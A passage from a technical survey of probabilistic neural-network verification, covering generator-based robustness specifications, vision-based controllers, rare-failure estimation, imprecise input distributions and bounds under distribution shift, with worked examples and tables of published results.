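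Real generators are much larger than this one, and their neurons add to the verifier's work. In the first study of this idea, the generator had 1,792 neurons before its output layer, compared with 296 in the smallest classifier.

### Global robustness relative to a generator

*Verification of Neural Networks: Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models* (Fijalkow and Gupta, 2019) trains a separate generator for each class. It defines a classifier as (ε, δ)-robust if, for every class, with probability at least 1 − δ over a random latent vector z, the classifier assigns that class to every image its generator produces from latent vectors within ε of z. The perturbation changes the latent vector instead of the pixels, so it can alter the slant or thickness of a digit.

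Checking the definition combines two methods from earlier sections. It involves drawing latent vectors at random, running a local verifier on the joined network around each, and counting the successful proofs. The result is probably sound, with the same margin of error as certified accuracy. Fijalkow and Gupta judged this too slow for comparing many classifiers, since each check took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes and a good estimate needs about 10,000 checks, which would take about a week at one minute each.

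They instead measured how often classifiers recognised generated digits without perturbing them. One set of GANs was trained on ordinary MNIST digits and another on digits that had been rotated, sheared and shifted.

| Classifier | Ordinary GANs | GANs trained on altered digits | MNIST test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary training | 98.89% | 92.82% | 99.79% |
| Large, ordinary training | 99.38% | 93.80% | 99.80% |
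| Large, trained on altered digits | 99.25% | 97.66% | 99.84% |

These classifiers score almost the same on the test set but differ clearly on the altered digits. Some of the errors may come from the generator. Five people looked at 100 generated digits and identified 96 correctly, and the other four were unrecognisable or looked like a different digit. However, training on altered digits raised the large classifier's score on the same generated images by almost four points, so at least that part of the gap came from the classifier.

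Fijalkow and Gupta also searched for pairs of nearby latent vectors whose images the classifier places in different classes. By following the gradient of the joined network, they found such a pair in less than a minute, even for a classifier trained to resist attacks. The images look like slightly unusual handwriting rather than digits covered in noise, so they are more informative about failures in ordinary use.

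### How a generator loosens the bounds

A good generator maps a simple region of latent vectors to a complicated set of images. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, explain why many verifiers fail on such sets. Suppose two latent vectors produce a face turned left and the same face turned right. The latent vectors between them produce the face at intermediate angles. Zonotopes and linear bounds describe convex sets, and any convex set that contains both end images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, a meaningless double exposure. A verifier that uses such a set has to prove the property for that image too.

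Their program, ApproxLine, instead follows the line between the two latent vectors through the network. Each ReLU layer bends the line where a neuron switches on or off, producing a chain of straight segments. If the chain gets too long, ApproxLine replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes and gives each box the total probability of its segments. It propagates the boxes with interval arithmetic, so the bounds are sound apart from rounding. At the output, it adds the probabilities of the segments and boxes that satisfy the property, much as ProbabilityBounds does.

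ApproxLine bounded the probability that a facial attribute stays the same between two pictures, using a joined network of nearly 100,000 neurons. The average interval was less than 0.2 percentage points wide and took under 30 seconds to compute, while a zonotope method proved nothing. For one face, ApproxLine showed that the attribute "no beard" holds for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the transition that adds a moustache. These results are very precise, but each covers only one line in a latent space of 32 or 64 dimensions, and a random latent vector practically never falls on a given line.

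*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) also verifies along lines in the latent space, after rearranging the space so that each direction changes one thing, such as the weather or whether a person's eyes are open. This makes complete verification possible with computation that grows polynomially instead of exponentially. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) uses interval arithmetic to verify over small balls of latent vectors.

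The generator's last layer causes a separate problem. It usually applies a sigmoid or a similar S-shaped function to keep every pixel within the permitted range, so an MNIST generator ends in 784 sigmoids. Splitting on ReLUs doesn't tighten the two lines that a verifier draws around each sigmoid. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, refine these lines only where they produce false counterexamples. If the verifier returns a counterexample that the real network does not reproduce, the program adds bent lines that exclude it and runs the verifier again.

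They tested this with a generator that takes a real image and produces altered versions of it, such as the same photograph in fog. The latent vector controls the alteration, and δ limits its length. For sheared digits and one pair of networks, the average δ they could verify was 0.104 with linear bounds, 0.139 with splitting on ReLUs, and 0.157 with both splitting and refinement. Results varied widely between alterations. Of 100 correctly classified digits, the program proved 96 robust to changes in brightness at δ = 0.2, but only 4 to shearing. The unproved digits include some on which it ran out of time.

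### Cameras in control systems

Control systems are the most developed use of this method, because their safety depends on a few physical variables. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images of 8 × 16 pixels. An image generator reduces the network's 128 inputs to four: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading and two latent variables for everything else, such as which part of the dashed centreline is in view.

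The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each by combining zonotopes with branch and bound. Zonotopes work because the program can keep splitting the ranges of four inputs until each set of images is nearly flat. The researchers then used the steering bounds to compute which cells the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft starts on the runway within 10 degrees of the right heading, and the camera only delivers images that the generator can produce, the aircraft is near the centre after 16 seconds and stays there.

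In a second benchmark, from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024), a car has to brake before an obstacle. A generator turns a distance and four latent variables into a greyscale image of 1,024 pixels. The paper's verifier left 38% of the starting states undecided. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) settled all of them. It also replaced the GANs with smaller generators, called world models, whose latent variables stand for physical conditions such as lighting. The table shows how closely each generator reproduced pictures outside its training data (1 means identical structure) and the results for 10,000 cells of starting states.

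| Generator | Parameters | Structural similarity | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | 430,000 | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, greyscale | 30,000 | 0.713 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GAN, colour | 3.86 million | 0.489 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| World model, colour | 29,000 | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

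A cell counts as unsafe if it contains at least one failing trajectory. The only complete result is for the generator that reproduces the pictures least accurately. That result took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, and Akinwande and colleagues expect the colour version to take about 3,600 hours. For the colour version, they replaced the benchmark's attention-based distance estimator with a convolutional one that is easier to verify but has more than twice the error.

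*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) trains controllers with a GAN that has ten latent variables and is simplified to make verification less computationally demanding. The 2025 verification competition included a benchmark that joins a generator to its discriminator to check whether the obstacle in the picture appears at the requested distance. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses randomized smoothing to certify robustness to latent perturbations, and *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) specifies the changes with text prompts instead of a generator.

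### Probabilistic programs and rare failures

A probabilistic program makes random choices, and later choices can depend on earlier ones. Unlike a GAN, it has a structure that people design, though its probabilities can come from data. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use an existing program that draws handwritten characters from 50 classes by combining pen strokes. They ask how often a classifier changes its answer when each pixel of a generated character changes by a small random amount.

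Each character has its own failure rate under this noise. Li and colleagues estimate the share of characters whose failure rate is at most t, for values of t as low as 10⁻¹⁵. Such failures are far too rare for plain sampling, so they use adaptive multi-level splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones:

1. Make 200 noisy copies of the character and measure how close each is to being misclassified, using the difference between the two relevant scores.
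2. Keep the 20 copies closest to failure. The score difference that separates them from the rest becomes the new level.
3. Duplicate the survivors to get back to 200 copies, then move each by small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches the point of misclassification.

Each round selects an event with a conditional probability of about 1/10, so ten rounds correspond to a failure rate of about 10⁻¹⁰. With ten random steps per copy in each round, this takes about 20,000 runs of the network instead of billions.

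Even so, the calculation takes almost two minutes per character. To cover more characters, Li and colleagues make 200 noisy copies of each one and assume that the score difference follows a bell curve, whose mean and standard deviation give a rough failure rate. They run multi-level splitting on only some of the characters and use those results to correct the rough estimates for the others. The table shows averages over 30 repetitions, with standard deviations in brackets.

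| Method | Characters | Time | Failure rate at most 10⁻⁵ | At most 10⁻¹⁰ | At most 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 | 7,357 s | 96.7% (4.5) | No estimate | No estimate |
| Splitting only | 70 | 7,262 s | 94.9% (2.7) | 87.6% (3.5) | 76.4% (4.7) |
| Splitting on 60, shortcut for the rest | 800 | 6,878 s | 95.0% (0.4) | 86.4% (0.9) | 73.5% (2.8) |

At 10⁻⁵, the shortcut reduces the standard deviation from 2.7 to 0.4 points. Splitting alone would need roughly 45 times as many characters for the same precision.

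These are estimates, not bounds. The copies in later rounds descend from a few survivors, so they can all converge on one kind of failure and miss another. The shortcut also extrapolates far beyond its samples. Under a bell curve, a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁵ corresponds to a threshold almost eight standard deviations from the mean, while 200 copies rarely reach beyond three. The corrections come from multi-level splitting itself, and no independent measurement of such small rates exists to check them.

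Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, had already proposed probabilistic programs as input models. They suggested using a sound method to find every region where failures might occur, then sampling mostly inside those regions and reweighting the results, but they did not test this approach. Their definition of robustness is based on pairs of independent random inputs that happen to be close together, which almost never occur with images.

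### Omissions and artefacts

The main objection to using a generator is that it can omit real images and produce artefacts, which are images that no camera or writer would produce. Katz and colleagues encountered both problems. One generator they trained suffered from mode collapse and only produced pictures between the runway's centreline dashes. The generator they chose often produced artefacts when a latent variable was near the end of its range, so they limited both variables to between −0.8 and 0.8 instead of −1 and 1. The smaller square contains only 64% of the original latent distribution, so a property proved there would hold with a probability of at least 0.64 for that distribution. In *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018) had recommended probabilistic guarantees because extreme Gaussian latents can also produce garbage.

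Omissions are a more serious problem than artefacts. An artefact can make a proof fail, but if the proof succeeds, it covers every realistic image the generator produces. Artefacts also have a limited effect on probabilities. If 4% of generated images are unreadable and a classifier gets 99% of all generated images right, it gets at least 98.9% of the readable ones right. But if the generator omits 4% of real images and matches the rest perfectly, the same classifier's accuracy on real images could be as low as 95%.

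Wu and colleagues reply that a failed proof is still useful because a person can look at the counterexample and decide whether to fix the classifier or the generator. This works well for artefacts, but images the generator omits can never appear as counterexamples. Wu and colleagues also cite a theorem under which a well-trained generator of their kind comes close to most real alterations, but they concede that its conditions may not hold in practice.

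Fijalkow and Gupta trained two GANs on separate halves of a larger collection of digits and got similar scores for every classifier. This suggests that the choice of training images matters little, but two GANs with the same design can omit the same images.

Katz and colleagues measured what a generator omits by using a verifier to find, for each training picture, the closest picture the generator can produce. The matches were clearly worse for the generator with mode collapse. But the training pictures came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, so this method can't detect weather or times of day missing from those pictures. The braking benchmark also uses simulated pictures, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generators to a real camera. With physical latent variables, users can at least see some omissions, such as lighting conditions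 the proof doesn't cover.

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) uses a flow model, an invertible generator that leaves no image out because every possible image has exactly one latent vector. The most typical images, which together have a probability of, say, 99%, correspond by design to a diamond-shaped region of latent vectors that linear constraints can describe. Proving that a property holds throughout this region shows that it holds with probability at least 99% under the model. The model can still assign real images too little probability, and its latent vector needs as many dimensions as the image has pixels, so it loses the main computational advantage of a generator.

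Another remedy is to verify a margin around the generated images. In the example, f never exceeds 0.5 on the bent line, and moving each coordinate by up to 0.05 changes f by at most 0.1. Therefore f ≤ 0.6 for every real input within 0.05 of the line in each coordinate, whether or not the generator can produce it. Counting how many fresh real inputs lie that close would give a lower bound on the share of the population that the proof covers. Katz and colleagues list combining generated variation with pixel noise as future work.

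## Input distributions that are only partly known: intervals of probability and distribution shift

Every probability so far depended on a fully specified input distribution, such as a uniform distribution over a box, a fitted population model or an image generator. Users often know less. They may know roughly how each input varies but not how the inputs vary together, or they may expect the population to change after verification. Interval analysis can bound distributions as well as numbers, and a guarantee built on such bounds holds for every distribution that fits what the user knows. Verifying the network under one distribution and calculating how much worse it could do under another takes less computation.

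### The effect of unknown dependence

The example network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) satisfies the property f ≤ 0.6 with probability 0.84 if its inputs are independent and each is uniform between 0 and 1. If a user knows only that each input is uniform on that range, and not how the inputs depend on each other, the probability could be anything from just above 0.2 up to 1.

Since f is the distance between the inputs, it is always 0 if x1 and x2 are always equal, which gives the upper end. For the lower end, when x1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, no possible x2 is more than 0.6 away, so the property holds. The probability that x1 falls in this range is 0.2, however x1 and x2 depend on each other.

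To get close to 0.2, let x2 be x1 + 0.61 when x1 is below 0.39, x1 − 0.61 when x1 is above 0.61, and x1 otherwise. This only swaps the two ends of the range, so x2 is still uniform. But f is now 0.61 with probability 0.78, and the property holds with probability 0.22. Replacing 0.61 with a number closer to 0.6 brings the probability as close to 0.2 as one likes.

Dependence between input variables can also change the result of verification. Six of the 13 income programs that FairSquare checked went from fair to unfair when the population model allowed the variables to be correlated.

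The same problem arises inside the network, even when the inputs are independent. Suppose a program has the exact distribution of each hidden neuron's output but no information about how the two outputs are related. For f to exceed 0.6, at least one neuron must exceed 0.3, and each does so with probability 0.7²/2 = 0.245, so f exceeds 0.6 with probability at most 0.49. That probability is also at least 0.4²/2 = 0.08, because f exceeds 0.6 whenever the first neuron does. The program can therefore conclude only that P(f ≤ 0.6) is between 0.51 and 0.92.

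Assuming that the neurons are independent gives a single number, but that number is incorrect. *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions* (Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes each neuron's distribution by its characteristic function, which is its Fourier transform. The paper gives an exact formula for the effect of a ReLU on one neuron, but its method multiplies the neurons' characteristic functions at the output, which is correct only if the neurons are independent. In the example, this would give 0.783 instead of 0.84. In one of the paper's trials, on a network with ten hidden neurons, the result differed from a simulation by 0.049.

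### P-boxes and belief structures

A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of cumulative distribution functions, a lower and an upper one. It represents every distribution whose cumulative function, P(X ≤ x), lies between the two at every x. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and an unknown upper limit between 0.9 and 1. Then for x between 0 and 0.9, P(X ≤ x) is at least x and at most x/0.9.

A sample can justify a p-box for a single input, because the DKW inequality bounds the error of the empirical cumulative distribution function at every point. With 10,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the margin is 1.95 percentage points for one pixel of an MNIST image, and it grows to only 2.7 if the p-boxes for all 784 pixels must hold simultaneously. But these p-boxes don't describe how the pixels depend on one another.

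To calculate with a p-box, a program converts it into a Dempster-Shafer structure, a list of intervals, each with a probability. The structure specifies how much probability each interval has but not how it is distributed within the interval. In the example, the lower half of the distribution lies in [0, 0.5] and the upper half in [0.45, 1], so each interval gets probability 0.5. The intervals overlap because the median could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.5.

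The probability of an event is at least its belief, the total probability assigned to intervals that lie entirely inside it, and at most its plausibility, the total assigned to intervals that touch it. So P(X ≤ 0.5) is between 0.5 and 1 here. The p-box gives a range of 0.5 to 0.556, and using more intervals would bring the structure's range closer to that.

An interval belief structure attaches a range of probabilities, rather than a single probability, to each interval of input values. For example, the interval [0, 0.5] might have a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, with the remaining probability in [0.5, 1]. Such structures arise when the dependence between inputs is uncertain, because the probability of a combination of two intervals is then uncertain as well.

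### Carrying the bounds through a layer

A copula describes the dependence between inputs separately from their individual distributions. It is a function C that turns the cumulative probabilities u = P(X1 ≤ x1) and v = P(X2 ≤ x2) into the joint probability P(X1 ≤ x1, X2 ≤ x2). For independent inputs, C(u, v) = uv. Whatever the dependence, C(u, v) lies between max(0, u + v − 1) and min(u, v). An imprecise copula is a pair of lower and upper bounds on C, which can be these two or tighter ones.

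Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) propagate both kinds of uncertainty through a network in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*. In an affine layer, which computes weighted sums, they take every combination of one interval from each input. For each combination, interval arithmetic gives the resulting interval for each neuron, and the copula gives the probability.

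With two inputs, a combination corresponds to a rectangle of cumulative probabilities, from u1 to u2 for one input and from v1 to v2 for the other. Its probability is

C(u2, v2) − C(u1, v2) − C(u2, v1) + C(u1, v1).

For an upper bound, Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues take the largest rectangle that the uncertain probabilities allow. They use the copula's upper limit in the terms with a plus sign and its lower limit in the terms with a minus sign. For the lower bound, they take the smallest rectangle and swap the limits.

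Suppose both inputs of the example network have the belief structure above, and take the combination of x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [0, 0.5]. Its largest rectangle runs from 0.4 to 1 for x1 and from 0 to 0.6 for x2, and its smallest runs from 0.6 to 1 for x1 and from 0 to 0.4 for x2. The probability of this combination is between 0.16 and 0.36 if the inputs are independent, and between 0 and 0.6 if their dependence is unknown. The pre-activation x1 − x2 lies in [0, 1] for this combination and is at most 0.5 for the other three. So x1 − x2 ≤ 0.5 holds with probability at least 0.64 if the inputs are independent, and at least 0.4 under any dependence.

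The program also records which combination of inputs produced each neuron's interval. It can then compute bounds on a new copula for the layer's neurons by summing the probabilities of the combinations that simultaneously put several neurons at or below given intervals. This preserves the dependence that the layer itself creates.

A ReLU acts on both ends of each interval and sends all negative values to 0, where their probability accumulates. The copula is not well defined below this accumulated probability, and when the probabilities are uncertain, the accumulated amount is not known exactly. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues therefore merge all intervals that start at or below 0 into one interval from 0 to the highest upper end among them. Intervals that start above 0 stay as they are.

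The merged interval is sound but loose. If we divide each input of the example into 16 equal intervals and assume independent uniform inputs, the method bounds P(f ≤ 0.6) between 0.648 and 0.883. Input splitting gave 0.781 to 0.883 with the same 256 cells. Where x1 is well above x2, the second neuron is exactly 0, but after merging, the program only bounds it between 0 and 0.125. With four intervals per input, merging leaves only the trivial bounds 0 and 1.

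After the last layer, belief and plausibility give lower and upper bounds on the probability of any linear property. These bounds hold for every input distribution compatible with the belief structures and the imprecise copula. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, and the number of intervals grows exponentially with every affine step. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented the method, so it has no benchmark results or running times.

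### Tightness and running times of related methods

The same research group has results for a simpler version, in which the copula is known exactly. In the seminar talk *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda consider the output ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2), with x1 uniform between −2 and 2 and x2 uniform between −1 and 1. The output is at least 2 exactly when x1 is at least 1, so the true probability is 0.25. The table shows three methods' bounds on this probability for independent inputs.

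| Intervals per input | Neurons' dependence unknown | Copula carried along | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.05 to 0.52 (0.02 s) | 0.23 to 0.27 (0.02 s) | 0.25 to 0.26 (0.02 s) |
| 1,000 | 0.062 to 0.502 (1.6 s) | 0.248 to 0.252 (3.4 s) | 0.25 to 0.251 (1.6 s) |

Using more intervals barely tightens the bounds if the program leaves out the dependence between neurons. With the copula included, the bounds approach 0.25 as the number of intervals grows. For Gaussian inputs, the copula method was less precise than zonotopes. It gave bounds of 0.064 to 0.093 with 1,000 intervals, while zonotopes gave 0.066 to 0.067.

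The zonotope method builds a separate zonotope from each combination of input intervals, assigns it the product of the intervals' probabilities, and passes it through the whole network. This resembles splitting the input on a fixed grid, except that the boxes may overlap, so the method also accepts p-boxes. Unlike the copula method, it requires independent inputs.

Goubault and colleagues ran the zonotope method on ACAS Xu and compared it with published results for ProbStar. The distance, angles and speeds followed independent Gaussians truncated to the input region of property 2. They divided the five inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, which gives 600,000 combinations. The table gives the probability of violating the property for four of the nine networks.

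| Network | Zonotopes | ProbStar, ignoring improbable regions | ProbStar, all regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,6 | 0% to 2.00% (46 s) | 0.0003% to 5.28% (207 s) | 0.0019% (1,424 s) |
| 2,9 | 0% to 7.75% (51 s) | 0.03% to 10.70% (505 s) | 0.10% (4,561 s) |
| 3,1 | 1.65% to 8.79% (44 s) | 3.05% to 7.26% (203 s) | 4.45% (1,086 s) |
| 3,7 | 0.01% to 13.61% (44 s) | 0.23% to 7.50% (331 s) | 0.40% (2,598 s) |

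The zonotopes gave a narrower interval than ProbStar on three of the nine networks and a wider one on the other six. They were at least three times as fast on every network, even though ProbStar ran on a somewhat faster computer. The regression trees of Li and colleagues, using a graphics card, gave still tighter bounds on networks 1,6 and 3,1, with violations of at most 1.53% and 7.67%.

Two other ACAS Xu properties, which hold for every input in their regions, show the size of ProbStar's numerical errors. For each property, the zonotopes took a quarter of a second to prove a probability of exactly 1. For one of them, ProbStar returned an interval of 0.9801 to 0.9804 when it ignored improbable regions and 0.9769 when it kept them all, so the second answer lies outside the first interval.

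On two rocket-landing networks with nine inputs, the zonotope intervals were at most 3.4 percentage points wide and took 69 to 84 seconds to compute. Goubault and colleagues also applied the copula method to networks with up to eight sigmoid layers that imitate the braking decisions of the European Train Control System, using both exactly known uniform input distributions and Gaussians with uncertain parameters. They say the method's weaknesses are the merger at each ReLU and its reliance on interval arithmetic, which gets looser in deeper networks. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) turns to sampling because the guaranteed bounds are so conservative.

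### Bounds on the whole output distribution

If the input density is known, a program can bound the output's entire cumulative distribution instead of one probability. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into polytopes and is linear on each. For a given output value y, the method cuts every polytope down to the part where the output is at most y, divides that part into simplices (triangles generalized to higher dimensions), and integrates the density over them. The result is exact if the density is piecewise polynomial.

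For other activation functions, such as tanh, Kofnov and colleagues build one ReLU network that lies above the original everywhere and one that lies below it. They bound other densities in the same way, with one piecewise constant function above and one below. Both approximations improve as the pieces get smaller, and the bounds provably converge to the true distribution wherever it has no jump. The calculation uses only the two functions around the density, so its bounds hold for any density between them. A user who knows the density only to within such a band can therefore also apply the method.

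They tested small networks on the standard Iris, Wine and Diabetes datasets, with random values for one to three inputs. The average gap between the bounds ranged from less than 0.01 to 7.6 percentage points. Estimates from 100 million random samples often fell outside the bounds. In one group of Iris tests, this happened at an average of 1,093 of the 8,000 points where they evaluated the distribution.

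Sampling is still at least as accurate overall as the guaranteed bounds. By the DKW inequality, 100 million samples determine the distribution to within 0.02 percentage points at 99.9% confidence, while the bounds in the same Iris tests were about 1 percentage point apart on average. The sample estimates fell outside the bounds mainly where the distribution is nearly flat and the bounds almost coincide. The number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is limited to networks with few random inputs.

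In *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) propose two ways to follow distributions through a network, neither of which gives guaranteed bounds. Abstract interpretation analyses a program by computing with simplified descriptions of its possible values, such as intervals or zonotopes, and the probabilistic version attaches probabilities to these descriptions. The first method fits a smooth curve to the distribution and uses the inverse of each layer, which a ReLU does not have. The second groups the inputs into clusters and runs the network on each cluster's centre. If we divide the unit square into a left and a right half, f is 0.25 at both centres, so two clusters would give P(f ≤ 0.6) = 1 instead of 0.84.

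### When the distribution shifts

Suppose a verifier has shown that a network fails with probability at most p under one distribution, and the network is then used under another. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Failure is an event, so if the distance is d, the network fails with probability at most p + d under the new distribution. If p is 0.001 and d is 0.05, the failure probability could be as high as 0.051. It rises from 0.001 to 0.051 if the shift moves 5% of the total probability from safe inputs to unsafe ones.

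A small failure probability p keeps this bound small only if d is also small, because d does not shrink with p. When d is 0.05, lowering p from 0.001 to one in a billion only improves the guarantee from 0.051 to just over 0.05. To guarantee a failure probability below 0.002, a user who has verified 0.001 must also show that d is below 0.001.

A limit on the density ratio gives a much tighter bound on rare failures. If the new density is nowhere more than c times the old one, every set of inputs is at most c times as probable as before, so a failure probability of p can rise to at most cp. With c = 2, a failure probability of one in a billion can rise to at most two in a billion. Boetius and colleagues proved that ACAS Xu network 4,3 violates property 2 with probability at most 1.75% under uniform inputs. If no combination of distance, angles and speeds is more than three times as likely in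 real traffic as under the uniform distribution, the limit for real encounters is 5.25%. The bound does not apply if the new distribution includes inputs that were impossible under the old one.

The Hellinger distance H lies between these two cases. Its square is 1 minus the integral of √(old density × new density), and the new failure probability q satisfies

arcsin √q ≤ arcsin √p + arccos(1 − H²).

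For p = 0.001 and H = 0.05, q is at most 0.0104. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this distance to bound a model's accuracy under shift. The method treats the model as a black box, so the model's size hardly matters. The paper reports the first nontrivial bounds of this kind for ImageNet, a large photograph dataset.

None of the three bounds uses information about where the network fails. A program that has divided the input space into boxes has some of this information, and it remains valid when the distribution changes, because whether a box is safe does not depend on the distribution. If the new distribution is known, one can add up the safe boxes' new probabilities without running the verifier again.

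For example, suppose the inputs of f become uniform on the quarter of the unit square where x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5. The probability that f exceeds 0.6 doubles from 0.16 to 0.32. The general bounds are much looser: the total variation distance of 0.75 limits the new probability to at most 0.91, and the density ratio of 4 limits it to at most 0.64. Reweighting the cells of the 16 × 16 grid bounds it between 0.234 and 0.438.

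The cells are also useful when the distribution is only partly known. If each input is uniform but the dependence between them is unknown, a linear program can minimize the total probability of the safe cells, with every row and column constrained to sum to 1/16. This gives a lower bound of 0.125, and a similar program gives an upper bound of 1. The true limits are 0.2 and 1.

### Sets of distributions defined by movement

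Total variation is a poor measure of small changes to images. If a new scanner makes every image slightly brighter, it may never produce an image identical to an old one, so the total variation distance could be 1. The 1-Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. A Wasserstein ball contains all distributions within a chosen distance of a central one.

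Local robustness proofs bound the error rate throughout such a ball. Suppose a network is certified at radius r on all but a share p of inputs. If inputs move by W on average, at most W/r of them can move by r or more, so the error rate under the new distribution is at most p + W/r. MIPVerify's first network is correct and robust to changes of 0.1 per pixel for at least 93.7% of new digits, at 99.9% confidence. If a new scanner leaves the labels unchanged and changes images by 0.001 on average, measured by the largest change in any pixel, W/r is 1%, and the network classifies at least 92.7% of the new scanner's digits correctly, at the same confidence.

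*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) contains a similar result for control systems, in which the guarantee for the original distribution has an extra term that depends on the ratio between the two radii. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, 2022) proves lower bounds on accuracy within a Wasserstein ball for changes such as shifts in colour, brightness and saturation, where some images may change more than others. These bounds apply to a modified model that first transforms its input at random.

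If the central distribution is a finite list of inputs, one can calculate the worst case exactly. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026), a paper on robot motion planning under uncertainty, sorts the inputs by their distance to a target set and moves the nearest ones there until the allowed average movement runs out. Suppose five equally likely inputs are 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 away from the nearest failure, and the allowed average is 0.02. Moving the first two uses 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.014. The remaining 0.006 can move a probability of 0.06 from the third, so the failure probability is at most 0.46. The simpler bound gives 0.6 at best. A verifier could supply the distances, since the radius it proves for an input never exceeds the true distance to a failure.

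A set of distributions can also consist of all those with a given mean and covariance. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) extends the semidefinite method of Fazlyab and colleagues to such sets. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of a quantity over the worst share ε of cases. Suppose the quantity measures how far the output is on the unsafe side and is negative for safe outputs. If its CVaR is at most 0 for every distribution in the set, then the probability of a violation is at most ε under each of them. Unlike a plain probability, CVaR also depends on how severe the violations are.

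### Justifying the assumed distance

Each of these guarantees depends on the assumed distance or ratio, which samples can rarely establish in high dimensions. *Dynamics of Data-driven Ambiguity Sets for Hyperbolic Conservation Laws with Uncertain Inputs* (2020) uses a theorem that gives a Wasserstein radius for samples of a bounded variable, but notes that working out the theorem's constants for every dimension can become cumbersome. *Learn-To-Propagate* also learns its Wasserstein balls from samples, with a stated confidence, and separately bounds the probability outside the region it covers.

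*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows how quickly the number of samples can grow. Its theorem bounds a model's true expected loss by a loss computed from n samples, with probability at least

1 − e^(−γn) (4/δ)^m.

Here γ is an allowance for statistical error, and m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the input space. Suppose the network has d inputs, each between 0 and 1, distance means the largest change in any one input, and δ = 0.05. Then m = 10^d. With γ = 0.1 and 99.9% confidence, the theorem requires about 4,500 samples for two inputs, 4.4 million for five, and more than 10^785 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

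A sharper theorem would need fewer samples, but it could not remove the problem. Any two MNIST test images differ by at least 0.33 in some pixel. If we split the test set into halves, the Wasserstein distance W between them is therefore at least 0.33, even though both come from the same population. At a certified radius r of 0.1, W/r would be at least 3.3, and the bound is useless whenever W/r is 1 or more.

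Total variation is no easier to estimate, because samples can show that two distributions differ but cannot, without further assumptions, show that the distance between them is small. For example, a source might pick at random from a fixed list of a trillion different images, all drawn from the original population. A sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain no repeats and look just like a sample from the original. But if the original population is continuous, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1.

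The bound on the shift usually has to come from knowledge of what could change. If a new supplier will provide at most 5% of the inputs and the rest of the population stays the same, the total variation distance is at most 0.05, whatever the supplier sends. If a group's share may rise from 10% to at most 20%, no other group's share more than doubles, and the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same, the density ratio is at most 2. If a camera's calibration can drift by at most two brightness levels per pixel, the Wasserstein distance is at most 2/255. A user can check these assumptions against contracts, census figures or engineering tolerances.

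If samples from the new population are available, measuring the failure rate directly on them is usually better, because the margin of error then doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or the distance from the old population. An assumed distance is most useful when nobody can sample the new population yet.

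## A small transformer: proving accuracy over all token sequences

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Local robustness has no obvious counterpart here, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Instead, one can try to prove how often a model is right over a distribution of sequences. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

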